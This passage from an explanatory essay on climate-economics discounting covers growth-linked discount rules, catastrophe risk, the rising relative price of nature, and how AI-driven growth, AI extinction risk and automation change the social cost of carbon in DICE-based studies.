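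Newell, Pizer and Prest (2022), in *A Discounting Rule for the Social Cost of Carbon*, built this link into a rule for governments. A fixed rate gives a dollar of damage in 2200 the same weight whether average income is then $150,000 (about 1% annual growth) or $5 million (about 3%). Their rule lets the rate, r, vary with growth, g, in each possible future. For a government with a near-term rate of 2%, the rule is r = 0.1% + 1.25g, and for one with a near-term rate of 3%, it is r = 0.8% + 1.53g. They chose the constant, δ, and the multiplier on growth, η, so that the long-run rates, averaged over many growth forecasts, matched the pattern that earlier studies had inferred from past interest rates.

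Newell and colleagues tested the 3% version in DICE. With growth known in advance and a fixed 3% rate, the social cost of carbon averaged $56 per ton of carbon dioxide. Making growth uncertain while keeping the rate fixed raised the average to $136, because a few runs with very fast growth produced enormous damage. Under the rule, the discount rate was higher in those runs, and the average fell to $78. They also tried multiplying average damage by the average discount factor, as if the two were unrelated, and got thousands of dollars per ton. Averaging discount factors is therefore safe only for damage whose size doesn't depend on growth.

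They also varied η, adjusting δ each time to keep the near-term rate at 3%. The cost stayed between $65 and $78 for calibrated values of η between about 0.7 and 1.5, but passed $100 when η was below 0.12 or above 1.85. Rich futures with large damage dominate the average when η is low, and poor futures dominate it when η is high, much as Dasgupta's point would suggest.

### Insurance against ruin

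All these averages are sensitive to the worst futures, and Weitzman thought the dispute was really about those futures. Using the IPCC's 2007 projections, he put the chance of more than 4.5°C of further warming within a century at about 15%, and of more than 6°C at very roughly 3%. The planet has not been that hot for tens of millions of years. In such a world, growth could turn sharply negative, especially if "consumption" includes what people get from the natural environment.

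The value of an extra unit of consumption, c^(−η), rises without limit as c approaches zero. Its average over all possible futures stays finite only if the probability of extreme poverty falls fast enough to compensate. It does when growth follows a bell curve with a known mean and spread. But nobody knows the mean or spread of growth in an unprecedented climate, so analysts must estimate them from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in those estimates makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be under a bell curve. Weitzman showed that the average then becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should give up almost everything they have to guarantee one extra unit of consumption to the future.

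He didn't take it literally, but he concluded that economists who leave catastrophe out of their models, or give it a minor place, have to explain why. Dasgupta found that if uncertainty is large enough, the standard way of adding up welfare can break down even with a thin-tailed distribution, in which extremes are not unusually likely, and that there may then be no best policy. He examined several remedies and thought none entirely satisfactory. The infinite result therefore comes at least as much from the welfare formula, which sets no upper limit on the value of relieving extreme poverty, as from any evidence about the climate.

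A more modest version of the argument doesn't depend on infinities. People insure their houses although the premiums exceed the average loss, because a fire would be hard to recover from. Weitzman thought mitigation spending should be judged the same way, as a payment to reduce a small chance of ruin. Nordhaus's comparison with ordinary investment works for mild warming, since a richer world can buy air conditioners and build sea walls. But at 6°C of warming, it is hard to name an investment that would make up for the losses.

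This is why Weitzman suspected that Stern might be "right for the wrong reasons". He regarded Stern's values for δ and η as extreme lower bounds, far from how people actually behave, and objected that the Review made results that depended on them seem solid. He suspected that fear of catastrophe had shaped the choice of inputs, when it should have been an explicit part of the analysis. But uncertainty about the discount rate could by itself bring a rate of 6% or 7% down to perhaps 2% to 4%, which would support a policy between Stern's and Nordhaus's. The risk of catastrophe might justify a stronger policy.

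Weitzman still preferred to start with the climate-policy ramp. He also wanted governments to research early signs of disaster and emergency measures, such as putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and to reconsider drastic emissions cuts after ten or twenty years. This plan depends on a warning that comes in time to act. Stern thought it would come too late, and Weitzman accepted that Stern might be right.

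### Nature becomes dearer

Even without a catastrophe, growth may not compensate people for damage to nature. Sterner and Persson point out that economies don't grow evenly. Factories can make more phones every year, but the supply of clean water, wild species and natural coastline stays fixed or shrinks. As other goods become plentiful, people will give up more of them for the same piece of nature, so nature's relative price rises.

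Farming shows why today's prices can mislead. It makes up about 24% of world output in the figures Sterner and Persson use, so losing 1% of it might cost 0.24% of output. Losing all of it would cost far more than 24%, because food prices would rise until food took up nearly everyone's income.

The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace natural goods with other goods. If the supply of nature is fixed and other consumption grows at g, the relative price of nature rises at g divided by this elasticity. With 2% growth and an elasticity of 0.5, it rises at 4% a year. An analyst who discounts at Nordhaus's 5.5% and allows for the rising price in effect discounts a fixed loss of nature at 1.5%.

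Sterner and Persson put this into DICE. They assumed that people get 10% of the value of their consumption from nature, set the elasticity at 0.5, and attributed half of all climate damage to losses of natural goods. They kept a high δ from Nordhaus's earlier work, which started at 3% a year and slowly fell. When other goods could fully replace nature, carbon dioxide passed 600 parts per million by 2100 on the model's best path, and warming eventually exceeded 3.5°C. When they included the rising price of nature, carbon dioxide reached about 450 parts per million and warming only slightly exceeded 2°C. This was close to the model's result with Stern's δ and no price effect.

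The effect almost vanishes when the elasticity is 1. People then spend a constant share of their income on nature, so a given percentage loss of nature always costs the same percentage of income, as DICE already assumes. The elasticity can therefore matter as much as δ, and nobody has a good estimate of it for nature as a whole. Sterner and Persson argue that the things hardest to replace should count most because their share of total value grows as they become scarcer, though they don't claim to have measured by how much.

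The term ηg is also hard to apply to the gravest human harms, such as death. It discounts a small loss of consumption because richer people will miss it less. But someone killed by a flood in 2125 loses far more than a small amount of consumption, and being richer than her great-grandparents doesn't make her death matter less. Richer people generally pay more to avoid dying. Some people may also not benefit from average growth. If the farmers whom mitigation protects a century from now are still poorer than the taxpayers who fund it today, an extra dollar is worth more to the farmers and shouldn't be discounted for growth.

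Economists can deal with part of this by changing the damage estimate instead of the discount rate. They can value lives and ecosystems at the prices future people would pay, and give more weight to losses among the poor. The estimate then depends heavily on those prices and weights, and a lower discount rate is a poor substitute for getting them right. The method also assumes that a policy makes only a small difference to an otherwise known future. That assumption fails, at any discount rate, for a policy that changes the chance of human extinction or the number of people who will ever live.

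## What does faster growth from AI do to the case for mitigation?

If AI raised the growth of consumption per person from 1.8% to 4.1% a year for a century, people at the end of that century would be about 60 times as rich as people today, instead of six times. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) projects growth of 1.8% in 2100 without AI and 4.1% with AI that changes the economy as much as an industrial revolution.

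The Ramsey equation multiplies growth by η, which is 1 for Stern and 2 for Nordhaus, so the faster growth raises Stern's discount rate by 2.3 percentage points and Nordhaus's by 4.6.

| | Stern, 1.8% growth | Stern, 4.1% growth | Nordhaus, 1.8% growth | Nordhaus, 4.1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 1.9% | 4.2% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| Present value of $1 million lost in 100 years | $150,000 | $15,000 | $6,100 | $61 |
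| Present value of 1% of output lost in 100 years, as a share of today's output | 0.90% | 0.90% | 0.037% | 0.0037% |

For a loss of fixed size, the AI boom cuts the present value tenfold with Stern's inputs and a hundredfold with Nordhaus's. For damage proportional to output, the boom doesn't change the present value with Stern's inputs and cuts it tenfold with Nordhaus's. So an analyst who expects AI to make people rich also has to estimate how AI will affect the damage. If extra emissions from AI made damage grow by 6.4% a year while output grew by 4.1%, the boom would not change the present value even with Nordhaus's inputs.

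Nobody knows whether the boom will come. If it has a 50% chance of happening, averaging the two discount factors for a fixed loss on Nordhaus's inputs gives an effective rate of 5.8%, much closer to the slow-growth rate of 5.1% than to the boom rate of 9.7%. The present value of the $1 million loss is $3,100, about half its value under slow growth. An analyst would have to be about 90% sure of the boom for the present value to fall tenfold.

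### Waiting for interest rates to move

An analyst who follows Stern's prescriptive approach can put a forecast of faster growth into the Ramsey formula today, while one who follows Nordhaus's descriptive approach takes the discount rate from markets and has to wait for interest rates to move. Their dispute therefore becomes partly about whether to rely on the analyst's growth forecast or the one reflected in market rates.

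Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that markets would react early. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and people who expect humanity to die out have no reason to save, so either belief should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). They defined "aligned transformative AI" as AI that pushes world growth above 30% a year, which would imply a real interest rate above 30% even with η = 1.

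Their theory depends on a link between growth and interest rates that earlier studies had often failed to find. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher long-term real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They called this evidence suggestive because the periods overlap and the countries are few. Survey data on expected inflation in 89 countries gave similar results. *AGI and the EMH*, their post of the same year, pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong about it.

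Interest rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but far below what 30% growth would imply. He added that 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. A descriptive analyst might therefore be unable to see the 4.1% boom in the example coming.

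By August the 30-year real yield was around 3%, and on 3 December the ten-year real yield was 2.95%, according to *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026). Investors interviewed for *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) attributed much of the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Big technology companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. Borrowing on that scale can raise interest rates even if nobody expects people to be richer in 2100.

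Two studies of how bonds react to AI news found the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading laboratories released major models. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

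On the simplest reading, with an η of 2, the average release led investors to expect annual consumption growth to be about 0.05 percentage points lower. Alternatively, investors may have come to think an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, was less likely. But Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations in which expected growth rises. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save much of them, or better growth prospects may make US government debt safer. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

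Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, studied the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail after temporary shocks pass. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. Around AI releases, however, their four estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 points. Federal Reserve officials disagree about the direction of AI's effect. Governor Michael Barr raised his own estimate of the natural rate because he expects AI to increase productivity and the demand for capital, while the chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to hold down costs, leaving room for lower rates.

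The interest rate can also stay modest when forecast growth is high. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, inferred from technology companies' investment that long-run growth would average about 7% a year, with a great deal of risk. In their model this raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. If growth were certain to rise from 2% to 7%, the rate would rise by five percentage points even with η = 1. As in the even-odds example, the possibility of no boom keeps the rate lower, so a prescriptive analyst who puts only the average forecast into the formula will discount too heavily.

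The descriptive analyst has a different problem, because a discount rate based on real yields rises with them whether the cause is AI productivity, data-center borrowing or public debt. If real yields stayed near 3% for long enough, the method that gave the US government its 2% discount rate would bring back a 3% rate and cut the government's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon by more than half. The cause hardly matters for comparing mitigation with other investments over the next ten years, but it matters a great deal for valuing damage in 2126, because a borrowing boom may be over in a decade and is weak evidence of how rich people will be by then.

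### A risk of extinction

Stern sets δ equal to the yearly chance that humanity dies out, so δ should include the risk of extinction from AI. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. If the whole 10% is treated as extinction risk and spread evenly over a century, it adds about 0.1% a year, which would double Stern's δ from 0.1% to 0.2%.

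How much this weakens the case for mitigation depends on how long the danger lasts. If the extra 0.1% annual risk of extinction continued forever, it would halve the total weight Stern gives to a permanent 1% loss of consumption. If the risk ended after a century, that weight would fall by only about 10%, because humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the century and Stern's original discount rate would apply after that. The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but lose control of their affairs. Those futures don't belong in δ, because climate change could still hurt the people living in them.

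Expected growth and extinction risk both raise interest rates, so a rise in rates isn't enough to tell them apart. With Stern's η of 1, though, extinction risk reduces the weight given to a future loss proportional to output, while growth doesn't change it.

People can also act on AI risk, unlike the asteroid strikes that Stern's δ might stand for. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety. In such models, how much AI risk to accept for growth depends heavily on η, because the welfare from extra wealth has a ceiling when η is above 1. No boom, however large, can then make up for a high enough chance of extinction.

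### When machines replace workers

Dasgupta's objection that Stern's values imply saving 97.5% of output failed in ordinary growth models because capital has diminishing returns. A second machine adds less than the first if one worker has to run both. Returns may stop diminishing if machines can do the worker's job. Growiec and Prettner explain that once machines substitute for labor easily enough, an economy can keep growing just by accumulating machines, without further technical progress. They think growth could then approach the historical growth rate of computing power, 20% to 30% a year.

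An economy like that is close to the one in Dasgupta's example, and his formula applies again. If capital earns 20% a year regardless of how much there is, Stern's inputs imply that people should save 99.5% of output. If they had previously saved 20%, their consumption would fall to less than 1% of its old level and take about 25 years to recover. With Nordhaus's inputs, they should save 46%, and consumption would recover in a little over four years. At such high returns, δ barely affects the saving rate, which is close to 1/η, so full automation would be a strong reason to reject an η of 1.

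On the best plan in this economy, Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates would both equal the 20% return on capital. They would still disagree about how much weight to give future climate damage that is proportional to output. With Stern's inputs, the economy would grow at 19.9% a year and the weight on that damage would shrink by 0.1% a year. With Nordhaus's inputs, the economy would grow at about 9% a year and the weight would shrink by almost 11% a year.

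Nordhaus examined this possibility in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He modelled an economy in which information technology replaces other inputs and growth accelerates without limit, then looked for signs of it in economic data. He concluded that a singularity was not near, but his data predate the current generation of AI. Most climate modelling assumes far less than full replacement of labor. In Ye and colleagues' fastest scenario, automation raises capital's share of income only from 30% to about 35% by 2100, so returns still diminish and the saving-rate objection has little force.

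### AI added to DICE

Ye and colleagues added an AI sector to the 2023 version of DICE. In their model, this sector competes with the rest of the economy for investment. Its output speeds up productivity growth and automates tasks, which makes the economy larger and raises emissions. Data centers and the equipment in them add more emissions, while AI applications such as better-run power grids cut some. AI also helps people adapt to warming, which reduces the damage.

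Ye and colleagues modelled two futures. In the moderate one, AI resembles earlier information technology and growth per person settles at about 2.1% a year. In the transformative one, growth rises to 4.1% by 2100. They based that figure on the three past industrial revolutions, each of which multiplied growth by between 2 and 2.5, and tuned the model to produce a similar increase.

If climate policy stays weak, with a carbon price that starts at $6 per ton and rises by 2.5% a year, warming reaches 3.4°C by 2100 without AI, 3.5°C with moderate AI and 4.2°C with transformative AI. AI applications would have to cut the carbon intensity of the whole economy by about 28% in the moderate case and 90% in the transformative case to offset AI's added emissions.

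Ye and colleagues hold δ constant at 1.1% and η at 1.35, both averages from a survey of economists. They describe their discount rate as constant, but the rate on consumption still rises with growth, from about 3.5% at 1.8% growth to 6.6% at 4.1%. They did remove the adjustments that the 2023 DICE makes to its rate for uncertainty and for the link between damage and growth.

The prices below are those on the model's best path, in 2019 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

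| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | Highest warming this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $69 | $79 | $132 | $356 | 2.6°C |
| Moderate AI | $53 | $61 | $105 | $291 | 2.8°C |
| Moderate AI, Stern's inputs | $118 | $139 | $225 | $463 | 2.4°C |
| Moderate AI, Nordhaus's inputs | $40 | $46 | $80 | $238 | 2.9°C |
| Transformative AI | $36 | $46 | $105 | $557 | 3.3°C |
| Transformative AI, Stern's inputs | $76 | $98 | $217 | $874 | 2.6°C |
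| Transformative AI, Nordhaus's inputs | $29 | $36 | $82 | $457 | 3.5°C |

Transformative AI roughly halves the optimal carbon price in 2025 but raises it by more than half in 2100. The price in any year is what people alive then should pay to avoid the damage from one more ton of emissions. People in 2025 are poor compared with those who will suffer most of that damage. With η at 1.35, a century of growth at 4.1% rather than 1.8% cuts the weight on a loss of a given share of income by a little more than half. Investment in AI also earns very high returns, which makes spending on emissions cuts less attractive by comparison.

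By 2100, the rich descendants are themselves paying for mitigation. Their economy is much larger, so each ton of emissions destroys more output. It would also emit far more without mitigation, and damage in DICE rises with the square of warming. The best path cuts emissions to zero by that date, whereas without AI it leaves 23% of them. In effect, transformative AI makes Nordhaus's climate-policy ramp steeper.

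The slow start depends partly on AI aiding adaptation. Ye and colleagues assume that AI could eventually prevent up to 42% of climate damage and will achieve half of that by 2050, but they acknowledge that there is no empirical evidence yet for the size of this effect. Under this assumption, the best path with transformative AI cuts emissions by 37% in 2050, slightly less than the 40% cut without AI. If transformative AI doesn't aid adaptation, the best path cuts emissions by 45%.

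The dispute over discounting still matters in these results, but less than it once did. With transformative AI, the 2025 price is 2.6 times as high on Stern's inputs as on Nordhaus's, compared with ten times in Nordhaus's own 2007 runs. One reason for the smaller gap is that the Nordhaus inputs here come from his 2016 model, which uses an η of 1.45 instead of 2. Stern's price also falls, from $118 with moderate AI to $76 with transformative AI, even though growth alone shouldn't change the weight he puts on proportional damage. Better adaptation probably explains part of the fall. Heavy investment in AI may explain more of it, because people have less to consume at first, which makes each dollar spent on mitigation a greater sacrifice.

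Assumptions about damage matter more than the choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's approaches to discounting. When Ye and colleagues replaced DICE's damage estimate with two others from the literature, the 2025 carbon price under transformative AI was $19 with one and $313 with the other.

### Can mitigation wait for AI?

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back. His argument relies on technology, while the economic version is that if AI will make our descendants 60 times richer, they can pay for emissions cuts themselves.

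Stern is hopeful about AI too. *Green and intelligent*, a 2025 article he co-wrote, estimates that AI could cut yearly emissions in the sectors it covers by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tons by 2035. The International Energy Agency's figure for the same year is about 1.4 billion. Ye and colleagues use 3 billion, but they object that optimistic estimates of this kind leave out the emissions from a larger economy. In their transformative case, with weak policy, yearly emissions in 2100 are 111 billion tons, compared with 62 billion without AI.

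They also dispute the idea that climate policy would hold AI back. With weak policy, the climate costs of AI's emissions cancel about a quarter of the gains from transformative AI (45% on Stern's inputs, 18% on Nordhaus's). The best carbon price reduces that share to about 1%. Less warming also improves the returns on AI, so limiting warming to 2°C raises the best rate of AI investment in 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%. Mitigation and AI still compete for money in any one year, but over the century each makes the other more worthwhile.

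The strongest argument for waiting is that the 2025 price falls from $69 to $36. But this result depends on governments following the whole price path and charging $557 a ton by 2100. If policy stays weak, the damage from a ton emitted in 2025 is $105 with transformative AI and $84 without it, because the ton adds to much greater warming in a much larger economy. A government committed to the 2°C limit has even less reason to wait, since transformative AI raises the 2025 price needed to meet it from $105 to $171.
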